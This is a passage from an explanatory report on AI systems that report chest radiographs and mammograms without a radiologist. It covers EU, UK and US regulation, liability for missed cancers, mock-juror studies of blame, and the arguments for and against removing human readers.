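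Vara presents ATMON as the oversight that the Act will require. It may meet part of that requirement, because people overseeing an AI that clears thousands of mammograms a day need software to alert them when something changes. But ATMON is automated and the Act refers to oversight by people, so a hospital would probably still have to name trained staff who receive its alerts, understand them and have the authority to suspend the AI.

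These rules do not apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, including the one on medical devices. Legislators postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

A high-risk system that reaches the market before the start date has to comply only if its maker later changes its design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. ChestLink and Vara's software could therefore avoid Article 14 until 2030 if their designs stay much the same, and perhaps for longer if the hospitals and screening programmes that use them do not count as public authorities. A major new version of either product could have to comply from 2028.

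The duty may change before then. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit requirements that overlap with equally protective rules in product law. A separate proposal from December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. If legislators adopt it, the details of human oversight for these products could depend more on device law than on Article 14.

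### The United Kingdom

Device law in Great Britain would probably not keep either product off the market. Under rules made in 2023, the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), will until June 2030 accept most devices certified under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The maker must register the product and, if it is based abroad, appoint a representative in the UK. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation.

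Britain's approval route still resembles the EU directives that preceded the Regulation. Under those older rules, much diagnostic software falls into Class I, for which manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA plans to move such software into higher classes. Stricter requirements to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025, and that September the agency set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care.

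Radiation law is the obstacle to autonomous reporting. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, which put the Euratom directive into British law, require hospitals and other employers to ensure that someone evaluates each exposure and records the result. That person must have adequate training, and the employer must formally entitle them to do the work. Software cannot meet these conditions, so Nash and colleagues conclude that a human has to sign off every report.

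The regulations do not require that person to be a radiologist. Trained radiographers already report many radiographs, and a hospital may let the referring doctor evaluate some images and record the findings in the patient's notes. A hospital could therefore try to comply by having the referring doctor look at each radiograph the AI had cleared. This would save radiologists' time, but it would replace a specialist's reading with a less expert one and give the referring doctor more work.

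Because the UK has left both the EU and Euratom, ministers could change the regulations without waiting for the EU. They would have to decide who is responsible for a report that nobody has checked, a decision that would also affect compensation.

In the UK, using AI in breast screening also depends on the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on which tests the national programmes should offer and how. After a review it funded in 2021 found the evidence for AI too weak, the committee did not recommend letting AI replace either of the two readers of each mammogram. The EDITH trial could change the committee's position on the second reader, but it does not test leaving mammograms unread by any human.

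### How the FDA authorises imaging AI

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe or effective.

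A maker with no suitable predicate can apply through the De Novo route if its device poses a low or moderate risk. It has to show that general device rules, plus special rules written for the new type, would be enough to keep patients safe. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category, and later products can use the first device as their predicate. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the strongest evidence.

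The FDA authorises most AI devices through the 510(k) route. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* lists 86 AI devices authorised between April and June 2026, 84 through 510(k) and two through De Novo. A De Novo application can take more than a year. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025.

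Under US regulations, radiology AI that detects, diagnoses or triages falls into four main categories. FindLaw reproduces some of the legal definitions, and the official text is in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*. Under each definition, a clinician is expected to read the image.

| Category | What the software does | What the clinician still does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | A qualified radiologist reviews the image |
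| Diagnosis | Helps to judge whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer | The user makes the diagnosis |
| Detection and diagnosis | Finds and characterises abnormalities | The user reviews the whole image and decides |
| Triage | Alerts staff to urgent images | Clinicians read every image as usual |

The law does not allow triage software to clear normal images. By definition, the software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the usual standard of care remains the default for every patient. Lunit's chest triage product, a typical example, flags radiographs that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung. Under its FDA clearance, reproduced by Innolitics, users may not base clinical decisions on its results alone.

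The evidence that makers submit reflects these categories. For a detection or diagnosis product, they usually run a reader study in which radiologists interpret the same cases with and without the AI. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to American radiology regulation, explains that health authorities often expect every reader to interpret every case, and that most authorised products are decision aids. Such a study tests whether AI-assisted readers do better than unaided ones, not whether a patient would be as safe with the AI alone, which the maker of an autonomous product would have to establish.

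An AI that reports normal radiographs alone would have a different intended use from all four categories, so its maker would probably need a De Novo authorisation or premarket approval. As of early December 2026, none of the FDA's published categories for these kinds of software covers an AI that reports without a physician. Vara claims that its certificate is the first of its kind anywhere, which also implies that no such product is approved for breast imaging in the United States. *Vara*, the company's entry in Grand Challenge's register of imaging AI, lists no FDA authorisation for its software.

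### The precedent from eye disease

In April 2018, the FDA granted De Novo authorisation to an autonomous diagnostic AI outside radiology. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, without a clinician interpreting the photographs.

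The FDA based its decision on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. According to its announcement at the time, IDx-DR gave the correct result for 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. The study tested the AI alone, in the kinds of patients and clinics its maker intended it for. A maker of autonomous radiology software would probably need a similar study.

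The case for IDx-DR was easier to make in some respects. It tests for one disease, whereas a normal chest radiograph report implies that the image shows no significant disease of any kind. Many people with diabetes also miss their recommended eye examinations, so IDx-DR could test patients whom no specialist would otherwise have seen. Radiologists normally read chest radiographs and mammograms in the United States, so an AI reading these images alone would have to perform as well as they do to avoid making patients worse off.

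IDx-DR shows that American device law can accommodate an AI that diagnoses by itself. A radiology company could not use IDx-DR as a 510(k) predicate, because the intended uses differ, but the company could take the same De Novo route.

### The federal law on mammograms

Device authorisation would not be enough to let AI read mammograms alone in the United States, because the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Under FDA regulations, these physicians need specific training and, to remain qualified, must have interpreted at least 960 examinations in the previous two years. The written report must name the physician who interpreted the images.

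If the FDA authorised an AI to clear mammograms alone, clinics still could not legally use it that way. The Mammography Quality Standards Act itself requires a physician to interpret mammograms, and the FDA cannot waive that requirement for a particular product, so Congress would have to change the Act. The change would also be more drastic than replacing the second reader in Europe, because only one radiologist reads each mammogram in American screening, and no radiologist would read those the AI cleared.

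The Act does not apply to chest radiographs. The main barriers to AI reading these alone are the lack of an authorised product and state laws that allow only licensed professionals to practise medicine.

### Proposals to change the American rules

In the most direct recent attempt to loosen the rules, a consultancy acting for Harrison.ai, a maker of radiology AI, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to exempt the four categories from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Companies would have assessed the risks of their own products and planned how to monitor them after sale. The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and rejected the petition on 1 April 2026.

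The FDA's reasons, as Carey reports them, also bear on autonomous reporting. The petition argued that a company with one cleared product had shown that it could develop others safely. The FDA replied that it had examined several years of applications in one category and had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance testing or its results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had an authorised product.

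The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if an AI's performance changed. The FDA disagreed, because the true diagnosis is often unknown when the radiologist reads the image. On a screening mammogram, for example, the radiologist may need a biopsy to tell a correct mark from a false alarm. If radiologists who see every image cannot reliably notice an AI's mistakes, a hospital where nobody looks at the cleared images is even less likely to do so.

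The exemption would have removed the FDA's review before sale, but it would not have legalised autonomous reporting, because the unchanged definitions would still have required a clinician to read each image. The FDA instead encouraged companies to use predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application.

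A broader change may come from the FDA's work on generative AI, which includes models that draft radiology reports. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts, from providing information to taking action by itself, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An AI that issued radiology reports alone would rank high on both factors.

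In the paper, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it closely afterwards, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This approach would suit errors that show up quickly, such as a rise in false alarms. It is riskier for an AI that clears screening mammograms, because a programme may need years of data to detect a rise in missed cancers.

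The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Covington, a law firm, notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to issue its main guidance, so formal rules could again be years away. The paper does not settle whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. Even if new rules follow, they may not cover products such as ChestLink, which score images instead of generating text.

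Palmer (2026) reports in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that, by June 2026, the FDA had given breakthrough designation to two products that interpret chest radiographs and draft reports. Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* that its own drafting software had received the same status in November. The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority review, but it does not allow the company to sell the product. The two chest products leave the final report to a radiologist, so authorising them would not create an American equivalent of ChestLink.

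## Who is liable when no radiologist has looked

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a screening mammogram in March 2027, in an EU country that allows autonomous reporting. The AI scores it below the threshold and reports it as normal, and no radiologist looks at it. Fourteen months later she notices a lump, and a biopsy shows cancer.

A patient harmed by an AI's misreading could sue the hospital or screening programme, the doctor who supervised its use of the AI, or the company that made the software. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, so the outcome would depend on the general law of medical negligence and defective products.

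| Defendant | If a radiologist signed the report | If only the AI read the mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or programme | Usually answers for its radiologist's negligence | Liable if it chose, set up or monitored the AI carelessly |
| Doctor | Liable if no responsible radiologist would have called the image normal | Liable only for careless supervision |
| Maker | Liable only if a defective AI contributed to the miss | Liable if a defect in the AI caused the harm, even if the maker was careful |

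### Negligence when a radiologist has signed

In Germany and the United States, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). English law is similar (Berz, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, 2026). Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would accept the same practice as proper. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that body's opinion must also have a logical basis.

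If a radiologist had signed the woman's report, experts would examine the mammogram and say whether a competent reader could have cleared it. She would probably lose, because most readers would have caught only about 7% of interval cancers in England. But hindsight could help her. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that jurors struggle to excuse a miss once someone has pointed out the abnormality and they can see it.

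She would also have to show that the 14 months made a difference. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a late diagnosis cut a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost because he would probably not have been cured even with an earlier diagnosis. The woman might do better by claiming for a mastectomy or chemotherapy that an earlier diagnosis would probably have spared her. Proving that the delay mattered is equally hard whether a person or an AI read the mammogram.

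### Negligence when only the AI has read the image

A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of the radiologists it employs. Berz points out that this rule fits AI poorly, because an AI is not an employee but a tool that a distant company designs and controls. The woman would have to show that people were careless. For example, the hospital might have used the AI on a type of examination its certificate didn't cover, kept an old threshold after replacing a mammography machine, or ignored a warning from the monitoring system.

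She could also argue that it was careless to have no radiologist read her images. English courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of preventing it. The programme could cite the burden of reading, roughly 126 hours per cancer in PRAIM. But Berz notes that these courts have been willing to question a doctor's failure to use available diagnostic technology even where serious harm was unlikely.

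Liability could depend on official guidelines. Berz explains that a doctor who follows them has strong evidence of reasonable practice, while one who departs from them needs to explain why. In Britain, where radiation rules require a person to evaluate each image, a hospital would struggle to defend a report that nobody had checked.

The supervising doctor never saw the mammogram, so the woman would have to criticise decisions such as approving the threshold. In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*, Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) expect American judges and juries to favour doctors who follow a rigorously validated autonomous AI. Their co-author Michael Abràmoff founded a company that makes such a system. The researchers also warn that a doctor who reviews an autonomous result may take on liability for it. A hospital that asks family doctors to glance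 at cleared radiographs could therefore move the legal risk onto people with less training in reading them.

Good records would matter to both sides. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep or disclose information it controlled. A hospital that cannot produce the AI's score, the threshold and the software version may be in a worse position than one whose records show an ordinary miss.

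### Suing the maker under Europe's new rules

Under product liability law, the woman would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. She would not have to show that the maker was careless.

The EU's 1985 directive on defective products does not mention software, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it applies. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The old directive still covers earlier products, so the woman's rights could depend on which version of the AI read her mammogram.

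A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A single missed cancer does not prove a defect. If the maker set the threshold so that the AI would miss 3% of cancers, the maker could argue that the AI worked as described in its instructions. A woman whose cancer was missed could reply that anyone who attends screening is entitled to expect an AI to catch a cancer that a radiologist would plainly see. Her case would be strongest if the cancer was obvious, or if the AI was missing more cancers on that hospital's machine than the maker had said it would.

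She would need internal data to show this, and the new directive helps her get it. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the software was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose this evidence;
- the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
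- an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

Even if none of these applies, the court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. A similar presumption can help her prove that the defect caused her harm. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by having radiologists reread the mammogram and showing that the cancer was not visible on it.

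The maker could not reduce what it owes the patient because a hospital ignored a warning, and no contract could limit her claim against the maker. It also could not avoid liability on the grounds that the defect arose after the sale if an update under its control caused the defect. It could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove that defence in some circumstances. The patient would have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible.

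A hospital could count as a manufacturer too if it substantially modified the software without the maker's consent. Loosening the clearing threshold beyond the permitted range might be enough.

Otherwise, she would get much less help against the hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which would have created new rights to information and rebuttable presumptions about breach of duty and causation (Freshfields, *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*). A European Parliament committee called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The official notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission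 Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

National rules therefore still govern negligence claims. In some countries, patients may find it easier to sue the company that made the AI than the hospital that decided not to have a radiologist read the images.

### The United States

An American clinic that let an AI clear a mammogram on its own would break federal law, which would be strong evidence of negligence. For other images, malpractice claims fall under state law. Juries usually decide these claims after hearing experts hired by each side, whereas German courts rely heavily on experts appointed by the court.

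Federal law limits patients' claims against device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval, unless the maker broke FDA requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed such claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) route. The law on De Novo devices is less settled. Premarket approval would give the maker of an autonomous radiology AI more protection from patients' claims than either of the other routes.

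Even where a claim can go ahead, proof is difficult. According to the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, as reported by Medical Brief, patients could struggle to get information about an AI's inner workings, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the harm. But makers often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, who was responsible for protecting the patient, and that defence is much weaker if no doctor reads the image.

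Saenz and colleagues expect little clarity on liability until courts have decided cases. For now, the best evidence on how Americans might assign blame comes from experiments with mock jurors, and in all of them a doctor made the final decision.

### Blame for overruling a correct flag

In 2025 Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published two experiments with 1,334 adults in total. Each participant read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

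| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its normal results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged radiologists considerably more harshly for overruling a correct AI flag. An AI that also missed the abnormality made no significant difference to their judgments unless they knew its error rate. Bernstein, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), thinks people often assume that AI is always right, so hearing about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. Participants may also have reasonably inferred that if an AI that is rarely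 wrong when it calls an image normal also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see.

A later experiment tested whether the order of reading matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already on screen, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had first read it without the AI. Reading twice takes longer, and it may do more to protect radiologists from liability than to protect patients from misreadings. In the Milan mammography experiment, readers who had already recorded their own opinion still often followed the AI's wrong suggestions.

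Doctors may judge each other in a similar way. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. They varied whether the AI recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor followed its advice. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the doctor's decision about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had supported it, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians rated accepting the AI's advice to give the standard dose at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. Their ratings matter because physicians serve as the court's experts in Germany. The study was about choosing a dose, however, which is quite different from reading an image.

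These attitudes give AI-assisted readers a reason to accept flags they doubt. A radiologist is unlikely to be sued for recalling a healthy woman, but if he or she dismisses a correct flag, the patient's lawyer can find the AI's mark on file. In the London arbitration study, readers rightly overruled the AI about 25 times for each cancer they wrongly dismissed, so readers who feared a lawsuit might recall many more healthy women.

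Autonomous reporting removes this pressure for the cases the AI clears, because no radiologist can overrule the AI on them. But the same fear could lead radiologists to recall more patients among the cases they still read, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### What makers and insurers cover

EU device law requires makers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the product's risk and the company's size. In its analysis of ChestLink, Hardian Health could only assume that Oxipit would accept full liability for its mistakes. Neither Oxipit's explanation of autonomous reporting nor Vara's announcement of its certificate mentions compensation. Vara does not say who pays for cancers missed before its monitoring system switches a site back to radiologists.

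The maker of the eye-disease AI IDx-DR bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News. Slides by its founder, Abràmoff, in CalTRC's *MDA Hopkins History of Biology and Medicine 2023* (2024), assign liability to the clinician when AI assists and to the AI's creator when it works autonomously. In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, the company, now called Digital Diagnostics, welcomed an American Medical Association policy that links autonomy with responsibility for managing liability. Saenz and colleagues note that makers can still limit their liability by contract, either by negotiating a cap on what they owe a hospital or by requiring the hospital to pay when its own staff are at fault.

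Some malpractice insurers exclude autonomous reading. Dark Daily quotes one policy under which "coverage applies solely to interpretations reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician" and mentions another that excludes AI entirely. Two policies do not show how common such terms are, but a hospital with either policy would have to find other cover or pay claims for missed cancers itself.

### Whether liability slows or disciplines autonomous reporting

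Speakers at a European health technology conference in June 2026 called liability one of the biggest barriers to AI in health care (Alexander, 2026, *HLTH Europe panel on AI liability in healthcare*). They said uncertainty over who is at fault makes clinicians hesitate. Lawsuits can also give a distorted picture of a system's effects, because a court hears about the woman whose cancer the AI missed but not about the healthy women who avoided a recall because of it.

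The argument for liability is that it gives someone a financial reason to prevent misses. Even a maker that does not publish how many misses it expects would have to plan for compensation payments. Berz adds that good average results can hide harm to minority groups. A patient's lawsuit could reveal such harm, especially now that European courts can order makers to disclose their data.

A rough calculation suggests how strong this incentive might be. American radiology malpractice payments averaged $344,197 in 2010–2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. At PRAIM's rate of one cancer per 5,800 cleared mammograms, paying that much for every missed cancer would cost about $59 per mammogram. Having two radiologists each spend 39 seconds on a mammogram would cost about $4.70, at the $3.60 per minute used earlier. If more than about 8% of missed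 cancers led to an average payment, compensation would cost more than having the radiologists read the mammograms. European payments may well be smaller.

The true share is unknown and could be very low. A woman with an interval cancer may never learn that no radiologist read her mammogram, or that one would have seen the cancer. Liability would give makers and hospitals a much stronger reason to prevent misses if programmes told women how their mammograms were read and had radiologists review the earlier images whenever a cancer appeared later.

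## Arguments for and against taking radiologists out of routine reading

At the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in December 2025, two radiologists from the University of Pennsylvania debated whether AI should report chest radiographs by itself. According to Klenske, who covered the debate for the meeting's bulletin, Saurabh Jha argued that doctors now order chest radiographs mainly to manage disease, such as checking the position of a feeding tube, and concluded that reading them no longer takes a medical degree. Warren Gefter replied that current AI is not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret every chest radiograph without a radiologist.

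In the bulletin's informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. RSNA does not say how many people responded, and most readers of a radiology bulletin have a professional stake in the answer. The poll also concerned AI that reads all chest radiographs, and the two men disagreed much less about the narrower task of clearing normal ones. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that Gefter thinks AI does well at identifying radiographs that are normal or need no action, so respondents who sided with him did not necessarily oppose products such as ChestLink.

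### The case for removing the reader

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | On some studies, a radiologist adds no accuracy to the AI. Her reading still takes time and money. | AI should report those studies alone. |
| Better use of time | Radiologists spend much of their day on normal studies. Difficult studies would benefit more from that time. | AI should take over the normal studies. |
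| False assurance | People who approve long runs of correct results stop looking carefully. Patients still take a signature as proof of a real check. | An openly automatic report is better than a nominal check. |
| Shortage | There are too few radiologists, so patients wait for results. Waiting can harm them. | An immediate AI report can be better than a late human one. |

Jha illustrates the redundancy argument with the white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist repeats. Hospital managers are more interested in cost. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, would start replacing radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allows it. Doctors Council (2026), a union of doctors in those hospitals, replied that technology should strengthen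 physicians' judgement, not replace it.

The best reply to the redundancy argument is that radiologists may fail to improve on the AI only because they combine its evidence badly with their own. In the chest radiograph experiment, a formula that combined the two was more accurate than the AI alone. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of brain bleeds on emergency CT scans, found that the AI and radiologists missed none of the same bleeds. However, two readers who each miss few cases will often share no misses by chance, and the mammography studies found heavy overlap. The reply is weakest for the images that AI scores lowest. In PRAIM, radiologists found only one cancer per 5,800 mammograms tagged as normal, so even combining the two opinions perfectly could have added little there.

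The evidence that AI saves time is weak so far. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 56% of British radiology departments saw no effect of AI on their workload and 37% saw an increase, so at most 7% saw a decrease. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comment Letter Clinical AI Guidance* (2026) also says that radiologists often spend extra time checking AI output. But a person has to check the AI these departments use, so Jha could cite the same figures to argue for removing the check.

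A more serious objection is that hospitals may use the freed time for more scans instead of giving difficult ones more attention. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that in a health system that introduced an AI for lung clots, the number of scans rose by 16% and each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, while reading speed and patient mortality did not change. Radiologists still read every scan, so hospitals can evidently handle more work without leaving images unread. The study does not establish that the AI was the reason.

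Blackstone (2026), in *AI Reads First*, argues that using AI only for paperwork would lead to more mistakes. A radiologist who misses something important in 4% of studies will miss 600 findings in 15,000 studies and 800 in 20,000. But the risk to each patient is the same, because a colleague with the same error rate would also miss 200 findings in the other 5,000 studies. Blackstone, a surgeon, has better evidence on speed. She cites an experiment in which five radiologists missed a major finding on 6 of 60 abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and on 16 of 60 at twice that pace. If hospitals have to read more scans, taking easy ones off radiologists' lists may be safer than making them read faster.

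The evidence for the false assurance argument comes from the experiments on automation bias and the fall in rejected flags at that health system. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard told RSNA that radiologists are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it". But a weak check can still be useful. PRAIM's radiologists found 45 cancers in mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, though the tag may have made them less careful. A hospital could test its checks by mixing images with known disease into the queue and counting how many the radiologists catch. A low count would give the hospital a better reason to drop or redesign the check.

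### Hinton's forecast and the shortage of radiologists

Keen recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists' jobs obsolete. But the number of US medical students choosing diagnostic radiology nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* adds that salaries stayed high and that the United States now has too few radiologists. Clinical Services Journal's *Half of Brits unfamiliar with AI in NHS* reports a 30% shortfall of radiologists in Britain.

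Hinton's forecast failed as a prediction about radiologists' jobs, partly because doctors order more scans every year. Jobs depend on demand, law and liability as well as on AI's accuracy, so the forecast's failure is weak evidence about what AI can do now. People on both sides of the debate give it too much weight.

The shortage of radiologists makes it more tempting to leave some images to AI alone, but doing so for normal chest radiographs would do little to relieve the shortage. One person would need at most about half a working year to report all the radiographs that the AI cleared across five hospital sites in the NHS silent trial. AI could save more time in mammography, since reading PRAIM's low-scoring mammograms twice would take three to four working years across 12 sites.

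Hospitals can also relieve a shortage of radiologists by training other people to read images. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*, the Oxford radiologist Fergus Gleeson says there is little evidence that radiologists report chest radiographs better than other well-trained people who do it for a living. More reporting radiographers would shorten the queue of unread images and keep humans reading them, though training takes time and money.

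### The case for keeping the reader

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected findings | An AI detects what its developers trained it to detect. A radiologist may notice other diseases. | Without her, some patients will miss out on a diagnosis. |
| Context | What an image means depends on the patient's symptoms and history. Most imaging AI uses only the image. | An AI's normal report may not answer the doctor's question. |
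| Repeated faults | One AI reads for many hospitals, while radiologists make their mistakes separately. | One software fault can harm far more patients than one poor radiologist. |
| Training | Trainees learn what is normal by reading normal studies. Autonomous reporting takes these away. | Future radiologists will be less skilled. |
| Loss of skill | Skills fade without practice. AI sometimes fails or becomes unavailable. | When it does, nobody will be ready to take over. |

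Silent trials already test the first of these arguments. The NHS trial identified its 31 significant misses by comparing the AI's results with radiologists' full reports, so the misses could include diseases that the software was not built to find. A trial of that size provides little evidence about very rare diseases. Extra findings do not always help patients. At the European congress in 2026, Annemiek Snoeckx, a radiologist in Antwerp, described trials that compared chest radiographs with low-dose CT in people with suspected lung disease. CT produced more incidental findings, but the patients' health outcomes were similar.

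Jha responds to the argument from context by saying that many chest radiographs need very little context. For those taken at the bedside, he would have the AI report only where the tubes are, whether the lungs hold more or less air than before, and whether a lung has collapsed. That seems reasonable in intensive care, where doctors usually know the diagnosis. It is poorly suited to patients referred by family doctors, since about one in 170 of those in LungIMPACT had lung cancer.

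This is a problem for his position. Patients in intensive care rarely have normal radiographs, and the first Danish test of ChestLink excluded images taken in bed. The radiographs that current products can clear come mostly from patients whose doctors are still looking for a diagnosis. The argument from context is weaker in breast screening, because the women have no symptoms and the most useful context is an earlier mammogram, which an AI could in principle compare with the new one.

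Whether repeated faults make AI more dangerous than radiologists depends on how rare the faults are. Suppose 500 radiologists each read 2,000 of a programme's million mammograms in a year. A radiologist who reads poorly for a year affects 2,000 women, while the same lapse in an AI that reads everything affects a million. The average harm is equal if the AI is as likely to have a lapse as any given radiologist. But the AI's harm would come all at once, and a programme might reasonably accept slightly higher average harm to avoid one disastrous year.

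Developers can correct a fault in an AI system everywhere at once, which would be impossible with 500 radiologists, but someone has to notice the fault first. Gefter said that autonomous AI needs continuous, real-time detection of changes in its performance, and that this did not exist. Vara's monitoring system, certified nine months later, is an attempt to provide it. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that its members worry about unannounced software updates, and it wants the British regulator to review significant ones. Releasing each update at a few sites first would limit how many patients a faulty one could affect.

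One point against the training argument is that trainees might see more cancers if AI cleared normal mammograms. In the earlier example, an AI cleared 60,000 of 100,000 women, including 21 who had cancer. The other 40,000 mammograms contain 679 cancers, or 17 per 1,000, compared with 7 per 1,000 in the whole group. A trainee reading them would therefore see more than twice as many cancers in the same number of mammograms. She could learn what normal looks like from stored mammograms of women who stayed healthy for years, which give more reliable feedback than live cases. However, she might come to expect cancer too often. Snoeckx has a different concern, that trainees who work alongside AI will confirm its answers and move on without making the mistakes they would learn from.

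The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to the fall. In training experiments by He and colleagues, however, novices who had learned with AI were later more accurate without it.

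Both results concern AI that helps a doctor with each case. Autonomous reporting might damage skill less, because radiologists would still read the difficult studies and could do so unaided. A hospital would probably lose staff sooner than skill, and would then lack people to take over if it had to switch the AI off. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Radiology's statement, recommends regular training and recertification of radiologists to prevent loss of skill, and suggests that this could take place with or without AI.

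### What patients would accept

In polling for the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported some use of AI in radiology as long as there was sufficient clinical oversight. This is poor evidence of whether they would accept AI reading images alone, because some may consider regular audits sufficient oversight while others may expect a radiologist to read every image. Half of Britons are unfamiliar with AI in the NHS, so their opinions could change as they learn more.

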